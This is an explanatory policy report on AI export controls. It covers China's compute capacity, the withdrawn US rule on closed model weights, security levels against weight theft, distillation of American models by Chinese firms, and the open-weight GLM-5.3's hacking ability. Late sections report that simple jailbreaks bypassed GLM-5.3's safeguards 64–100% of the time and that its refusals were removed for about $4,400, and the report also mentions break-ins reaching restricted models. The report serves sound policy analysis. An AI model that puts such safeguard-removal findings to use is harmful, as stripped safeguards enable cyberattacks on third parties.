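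One estimate puts Horinger at about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger could have about 3% to 12% of its capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none of the sites reviewed comes close to Colossus 2.

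The Horinger study is also evidence that large sites are easy to detect. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land in October 2023, twenty months before the first building began operating. Later images showed moving fans and what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers. Smaller or underground sites would be harder to find, and overhead images can't show which models a site is running.

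National output is a better measure of scarcity than any one site, and the gap in output is wider still. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a processor supplied with data. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

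Huawei has kept producing chips despite the shortage, but the control has forced it to use worse designs. Epoch AI thinks half of the 2026 chips use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Another 430,000 probably rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on memory from further smuggling. That leaves only 240,000 with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

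Finished chips also get past export controls. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using 5G networks against chip trafficking, collects recent cases. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a California server business, whom prosecutors accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers along similar routes. By one estimate, $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

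At the $40,000 apiece that Epoch AI assumes, a billion dollars would buy about 25,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together would have roughly three-quarters of Horinger's computing power. This is an upper guess, since the real shipments probably included older chips at inflated prices, but even half as much would be a substantial addition. In the cases that reached prosecutors, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later. *Hardware-Level Governance* attributes this delay to export rules that assume someone can check where a chip goes after its sale, spot detours through third countries and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent computing power, but provide no means of doing so. A US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access to chips, which buyers of smuggled chips don't need.

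Chinese developers are also switching to Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for a site with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a chip with about half the processing power of an H100. The site would roughly match Horinger and use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented, but to train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they have to. In the cheapest-route model, chip controls have made the route of training alone more expensive but have not closed it.

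Denying the target an input also gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges. Cremean (2025) concludes in *AI Export Controls* that hardware controls bring limited benefits even if the government implements them efficiently, and may be counterproductive overall. However, the production figures suggest that Huawei won't catch up soon. The US government could close much of the gap by relaxing its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

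It is much less clear how much the shortage of chips holds back Chinese models. Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, yet a Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind closed models. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and more efficient training could all help explain this, but no one has a good estimate of how much each contributes. Chip controls probably limit how many large models a country can train, and how many people can use them at once, more than they limit how good its best model is.

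## What did the US rule on closed model weights do, and why was it withdrawn?

Limits on chips don't control models that have already been trained. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, widened the limits on chip exports and added a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the next administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

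### What counted as a controlled model

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of items that need an export licence for at least some destinations. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights out of the United States, move them between foreign countries, or pass them to someone else within a foreign country. The requirement applied to Japan as well as China, although the exceptions for allies were generous.

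The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, and outsiders can work out much of the rest, but without trained weights the model's output is meaningless. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. The agency named advanced military applications among the dangers, yet its example of a leak involved a terrorist group gaining permanent use of a model.

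The US government set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because it thought controlling smaller models would be futile, since they were already on computers around the world and foreign developers could supply them. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. It also accepted that training compute was only a proxy for capability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

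The list entry includes a worked example of how to count. Take a very simple network with *N* learned numbers. Passing one item of data through it takes 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each number. Working out how to adjust the numbers takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* items therefore takes

*operations* = 6 × *N* × *D*

The same formula is a common approximation for language models. A model with a trillion parameters, all active, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (word fragments). Fine-tuning counted towards the total, so a closed model that finished its first training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could cross the threshold later. Collecting and cleaning the data didn't count.

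BIS also tried to deal with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company used 10²⁴ operations to train a small model, largely on the outputs of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶. The small model would count as having taken more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations and need a licence, even if it was fairly weak. The provision relied on knowing what a developer had trained on, which outsiders usually can't see in the finished weights.

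Some of the models BIS worried about would come from abroad. US export law already covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS extended the idea to AI by treating a data centre as a plant, its controlled chips as major components, and the weights as the product. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to an Indian customer, even if it had trained the model further on uncontrolled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that the agency could enforce this claim of jurisdiction.

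### Who could receive the weights

The rule divided countries into three tiers. Its text, archived in AGORA as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives the terms for each.

| Tier | Members | Closed weights above the threshold | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they stored the weights securely | Generally no licence, once the buyer had certified how it would use them |
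| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland | Presumption of denial for companies based there | Approval likely up to a national allocation |
| Embargoed | China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A *presumption of denial* means that BIS will refuse an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

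The recipient's nationality mattered more than where its computers were. A British company could have kept controlled weights in Kenya if the building met the security conditions, but a Kenyan company with an office in London would have needed a licence and probably would not have got one. For weights, the rule's three tiers of countries were closer to two, because an Indian company would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one. The main difference between India and China was that an American cloud provider could have stored the weights in India but not in China.

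The middle tier also included some close allies. Poland, Portugal and Greece were not among the 18 partners, although all three belong to both NATO and the European Union.

The middle tier mattered more for chips. BIS rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which combines their speed with the precision of their arithmetic. Each country in the tier had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. If one company had held a country's whole allocation and run the chips at 40% of their peak speed, it could have done 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A country could double its allocation by giving the US government assurances. BIS-approved data-centre operators could install far more, up to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027.

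The control on weights largely did not cover access by foreign employees or use of hosted models. US law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. BIS waived this for permanent employees of companies from favoured countries, so a Chinese engineer at an American developer could work with the weights without a licence. The rule also added no restrictions on hosted access, because BIS wanted people around the world to use the best American models without holding a copy. By contrast, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted access to the service itself.

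### Published models and a moving threshold

The rule exempted published weights, however much computation had gone into training them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. For example, independent researchers could study open models for dangers, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation apps.

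The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted closed models made by training an open model further, as long as the extra training was small. The official text gives two different limits. The preamble allows 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25%, whichever is higher, but the list entry, which has legal force, gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵. The larger figure is probably the intended one, because it is exactly a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold. It is also unclear what the 25% is a percentage of. The entry refers to operations "defined in Note 2", which could mean those used to train the model itself or those needed to match the best open model.

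Both readings give the same result in this example. An open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold, but the weights stay exempt because the addition is within the allowance. If the company adds 3 × 10²⁵ instead, the weights lose the exemption and the company may need a licence to export them. It could regain the exemption by publishing the weights.

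Military contractors would rarely have come near this limit, because fine-tuning takes so little compute. A company adapting an open model to fly drones would have used a tiny part of its allowance. The rule was meant to control access to the best base models, and it left most later adaptation unrestricted.

The last exclusion was for closed models less capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. This is the same logic as in the cheapest-route model.

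BIS needed a way for companies to check whether a closed model was exempt. The list entry set a threshold at the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open one on an average of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Companies could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify a model. To give them some certainty, the threshold would rise as better open models came out but would not fall when training methods improved.

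The test still measured the operations used in training, not capability. An old closed model that had been trained inefficiently, with a great deal of computation, could therefore have stayed under control after an open model overtook it. If a developer had found a way to train a newer closed model with less computation, that model could have been exempt even if it was better than any open one.

This exclusion would probably matter much more now than it did in January 2025. The best open model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so a threshold that followed open models closely might have kept a given level of capability under control for no more than about three months. A stricter rule wouldn't have helped much, though, because as long as publishing model weights is legal, controlling closed models that are weaker than open ones costs their developers money without denying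 a foreign army any capability.

### How companies had to store the weights

Companies that used the exception for favoured countries had to keep the weights in a facility that met three sets of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave them until 15 January 2026 to comply.

The first set covered the building and its computers, which had to meet a demanding federal security standard. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms couldn't have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

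The second set of requirements was specific to AI. The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. For each one, it had to determine the rate at which the interface needed to send out data, and cap the output at that rate. If a thief could have extracted the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow API, for example one that only answers questions or only does fine-tuning.

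For a file the size of Kimi K3, six months means about 100 kilobytes a second, less than a thousandth of the speed of a one-gigabit connection. A chatbot with a few thousand simultaneous users could easily send out text faster than that, so most commercial services would have needed the narrow API. The limit makes sense as a defence against theft because weights are far larger than answers. An interface that can send out only answers leaks weights very slowly, which gives an operator who monitors it time to notice.

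The third set of conditions covered staff. Anyone with unescorted access had to be vetted, and people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country weren't eligible. The operator also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

The security conditions end with a clause headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in the document prevents anyone from deliberately publishing weights, data or code. A company that had to keep its weights in a windowless room could lawfully post them on the internet the next day. The conditions were meant to stop theft, so they protected weights only while the developer chose to keep them secret.

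The rule also left a gap within the United States. Export controls apply only when something crosses a border or changes hands, so a developer that kept its weights in the country and didn't want approved status for its data centres had no security duties under the rule.

### Why the government dropped it

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. None of BIS's stated reasons was that controls on weights wouldn't work. The complaint about a second tier seems to have been mostly about chips, which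 many governments wanted for their own data centres. A separate rule on weights might have met less opposition.

The rule then stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies couldn't tell whether parts of it that restated earlier guidance were still valid. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, eased one of the older chip controls by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.

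The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, formally rescinded 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule. It states that the government had never enforced the rule.

The withdrawn rule provides very little evidence about whether such a control works. Nobody knows whether licences would have kept weights away from a foreign army, whether foreign developers would have applied for licences, or whether BIS would have noticed if they hadn't. Neither opponents nor supporters of upstream control can fairly cite the rule as evidence for their position.

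The rule's text is more informative. It shows that officials could define a controlled model well enough for a developer to check most cases with arithmetic, although this became difficult in places, particularly with synthetic data and comparisons between closed and open models. In the text, people who favoured control also conceded that restricting models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

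The withdrawal is also evidence that such controls may not last. A new administration abandoned the rule within four months, before companies had to comply. BIS had issued it without a vote in Congress, and no treaty required it. If another country had agreed to restrict its own models in return, it would have had no guarantee that the next US president would keep the rule.

### What replaced it

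The November 2026 rule is about chips that companies rent. A Chinese company already needed a licence to import the most advanced American chips, but it could pay to use the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

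Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. BIS decides each application on its merits. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take roughly ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the new rule applies to much smaller projects than the old control on weights did.

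The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share a workload. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, though it would struggle to combine them for one large training run. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing this have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements can be contested.

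Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. So the government has kept a version of country tiers, with far fewer countries in the middle tier. It also kept the part of the 2025 rule that extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination.

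This is an end-use control on an upstream input to AI models, because whether a chip needs a licence depends on who will use its computing power. It may make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models abroad, but it does not restrict a model once training is finished. Now that 4E091 has been withdrawn, an American developer can store its closed weights in an Indian or Brazilian company's data centre without the licence that the 2025 rule would have required. Older controls on military end uses still apply, and the Commerce Department can restrict particular models by order, as it did with Anthropic's.

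## Can limits on closed base models be enforced?

BIS never enforced its rule on closed weights, so the best evidence on whether such a limit could work is what already happens to closed models. A foreign army that wants a restricted model's abilities could steal the weights, train a weaker model on the restricted model's answers, use a model below the legal threshold, or wait for developers in its own country to catch up.

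### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the usual standard for measuring protection against theft. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attack that a system could probably withstand.

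| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, criminal groups making little effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
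| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies, in attacks they can mount over 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | The most capable states, in a handful of operations | 8 |

Protecting weights from a capable foreign military would require security level 4 or 5 (SL4 or SL5). RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. That level would require developers to keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and the exception would always apply to a company that sells hosted access.

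The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, as the 2025 US rule would have required. Supporters called the cap very useful and cheap, while opponents called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

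Leading developers are at about SL3. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company had reached that level by July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which aimed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own staff, but to stop state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the reviews as placing both companies at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

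Recent break-ins fit that assessment. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected users. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron took over two employee accounts at OpenAI in July. Using a model or an employee's account falls far short of copying the weights, but a state has far more resources than a startup.

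The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because national-security experts told RAND's researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know of, and such intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

Developers could protect their weights better, but probably not soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to enable US developers to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The task force expects that, on the current path, AI will be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5. For now, leading developers can probably keep their weights from a militia, but not from a major intelligence service that makes stealing them a priority.

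### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no break-in. A developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) on them. For each question *x* and answer *y*, the training adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely:

maximise Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*)

Developers use the same method to train models on text written by people. The advantage of a teacher model is the data it produces. A strong model may need a lot of computation to solve a hard problem, but once it has written out a solution, the student model can learn from the steps without discovering them itself.

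Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for an article that AsiaOne also ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

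Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and training the new model still takes computing power. But it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. The missing abilities matter less to an army than to a company selling a general chatbot, because a drone needs a small model that does a few things well.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about Chinese distillation of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of organised campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024. They say Z.AI had collected several billion tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026,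 and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the cost of data acquired this way. They think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but don't accuse it of directing them.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. The technique is indeed standard, and Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that AI companies largely accept its use by academics who aren't building a competing product. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

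It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

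The volume of copied text doesn't show how much it improves a model. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with its models in about six weeks. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is about 29 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 17 trillion needed for a trillion-parameter model's training to reach 10²⁶ operations. But the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 well-chosen examples were worth training on, so a small share of the data could account for a large share of a particular skill. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result.

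According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agencies recommend that developers get better at detecting unusual activity, share what they find with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would also get altered answers and would have no way of knowing.

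Uren doubts that such measures will achieve much. Distillation is a by-product of a large grey market that sells American models to Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations, and a developer who buys those records never has to contact the American company. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

Punishing the companies is possible but politically risky. In June 2026 the US government was reportedly about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

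Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more optimistic. In an April 2026 memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers had a similar worry about depending on other developers' breakthroughs. A developer that relies on distilling another's model will have trouble overtaking it, but an army may be content with a model that is a few months behind.

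### Why 10²⁶ operations means less each year

A fixed compute threshold doesn't account for improvements in methods, which change how much ability a given amount of training produces. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a model that needed exactly 10²⁶ operations when BIS issued its rule, those estimates imply the following:

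| Date | Operations needed, falling 3 times a year | Operations needed, falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slow rate, a developer could by January 2027 train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the computation set as the rule's threshold. The slow rate is therefore enough to make the threshold obsolete, even if the fast one does not last two years. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has the same problem. It allows a Chinese company to rent roughly 760 H100s in one place, and these would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about fourteen months using the methods of two years later, and in under seven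 weeks using those of four years later.

Further training after the first run also weakens the threshold. The 2025 rule counted all these operations equally, though some improve a model far more than others. Even if each of the Shanghai project's 10,750 examples was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken a 72-billion-parameter model about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. The rule's provision on distillation wouldn't have helped, since the copied answers made up far less than a tenth of the model's training.

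Computation at the time of use doesn't count at all. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on a 1,000-token answer. Making a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeping the best uses about 2 × 10¹⁹. The weights are the same, but the second method may solve problems that the first can't, especially when software can check whether an attempt worked. It also needs many chips, so chip controls have some value even after training is finished.

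If a government kept raising the threshold to match the largest training runs, it would exempt smaller models that are now as dangerous as the ones it first meant to control. If it instead kept lowering the threshold to cover models at a fixed level of danger, it would bring in more developers every year, until upstream control lost its main administrative advantage of having only a few companies to watch. Testing what models can do would avoid this problem, but a regulator can run such tests only after training has finished, and only on models it knows about.

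### Catching up independently

Even if a government had perfect security, stopped all distillation and kept its threshold up to date, rivals could still train their own models. By Raschka's and Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight models are about three to four and a half months behind closed ones. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives an example from cybersecurity, which has military uses. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The committees concluded that the United States can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

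These figures could be wrong in either direction. American companies hold back some of their models, so the true lead may be longer. But Anthropic argues in a position paper on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army. A comparison of published models would not include such a model.

Zhipu is also a doubtful example of independent development, given the accusation that it extracted billions of tokens from American models. If distillation explains most of its progress, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead; otherwise, the lead is short however tightly American companies control access to their models' answers. Research methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that useful know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation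 is sometimes enough to pass it on. Guarding the weights doesn't protect this know-how.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that trying to preserve the American lead may have shortened it. The gap narrowed during three years of chip controls, and they think the controls pushed China into building cheaper, self-sufficient technology. They note that when the US allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government discouraged the country's developers from buying it, to protect demand for Chinese chips. This is good evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient, but weaker evidence that the controls backfired, because nobody knows how fast the gap would have narrowed without them.

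### What a delay is worth

If a foreign army will eventually get the capability anyway, an upstream control can only delay that. The delay gives time to fix software flaws or to stay ahead in contests where relative ability matters.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. With a lead of about five months, theft would erase months. Suppose that rivals need *L* months to catch up on their own, and that each month there is a chance *p* that they steal the weights first. The expected delay in months is then

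*E* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*) / *p*

If a model had a 10% chance of being stolen each month (an invented figure), theft would cut a 24-month lead to an average of 9.2 months, but a 5-month lead only to 4.1. Good security therefore helps most when the lead is long. Harjas would reply that some months matter much more than others. If a stolen model could do AI research by itself, even a short lead might be decisive.

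The delay a control causes is how much later the target gets a capability than it would have without the control. This differs from the lag between two countries' models, because a developer can be months behind for reasons unrelated to controls. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the closed models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no export rule stops Amazon from buying chips. Companies also keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, so a legal ban adds delay only where they would otherwise have shared the weights or guarded them badly.

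To measure the delay, a government could choose a set of militarily relevant tasks, keep them secret so that developers can't train on them, and record when the first model from each country passes. It could then check whether the restricted country's lag grew after a control took effect, and whether it grew more than the lag of developers elsewhere who had been equally far behind but weren't subject to the control. If the restricted country's lag went from five months to eight while the others' stayed at five, the control probably added about three months. These tests would only show the latest date by which a foreign army could have had the capability, so the real delay would be shorter if the army had trained a better model in secret.

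## What can still be controlled once weights are published?

Stealing or distilling a closed model takes effort, and its developer can make both harder. If the developer publishes the weights, a foreign army only has to download them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers then lose control, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Several chokepoints remain, although most affect businesses more than armies.

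### What the developer gives up

A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can't recall published weights or know who has a copy. Download counts are little help, because one person can download the file and pass it to a thousand others.

The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes. If testers find that a hosted model gives dangerous help, the developer can add a filter that day for every customer. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

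The developer also doesn't see what people do with the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging and monitoring among the jobs that pass to whoever runs a downloaded model. A bank or an army might do all of these well, but an army wouldn't show its logs to a foreign developer.

Safeguards don't last either, because anyone who has a model's weights can change them so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This matters most for uses that the model would otherwise refuse, such as breaking into a computer. Many military users wouldn't need to remove the safeguards, since routine planning requests wouldn't usually trigger a refusal.

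### What GLM-5.3 showed

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced the model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model.

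*Beijing's AI Playbook*, published by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on 20 November 2026, compares GLM-5.3's hacking ability with that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also says that anyone can strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

The comparison comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested both models and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The other main evidence is a 17 September assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) compares the two sets of results in *Open weights, no brakes*. Z.ai also published its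 own scores, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
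| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

The committees' comparison is accurate. The gap between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance. But Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and GLM-5.3 did much worse than newer American models at turning flaws into working attacks. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In their foreword, the committee chairmen repeat CAISI's finding that it leads open-weight models but not the estimate of how far it trails American ones.

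The cost figure is also right. According to Vonk, Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, with no loss of ability on science questions. Modified versions were online within days of the release. Vonk adds that Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits if customers distrust open ones. This is a good reason to want a second source, and CAISI provides one on the model's abilities. The figures for removing the safeguards come only from Anthropic, although the modified versions online show that other people could remove them too.

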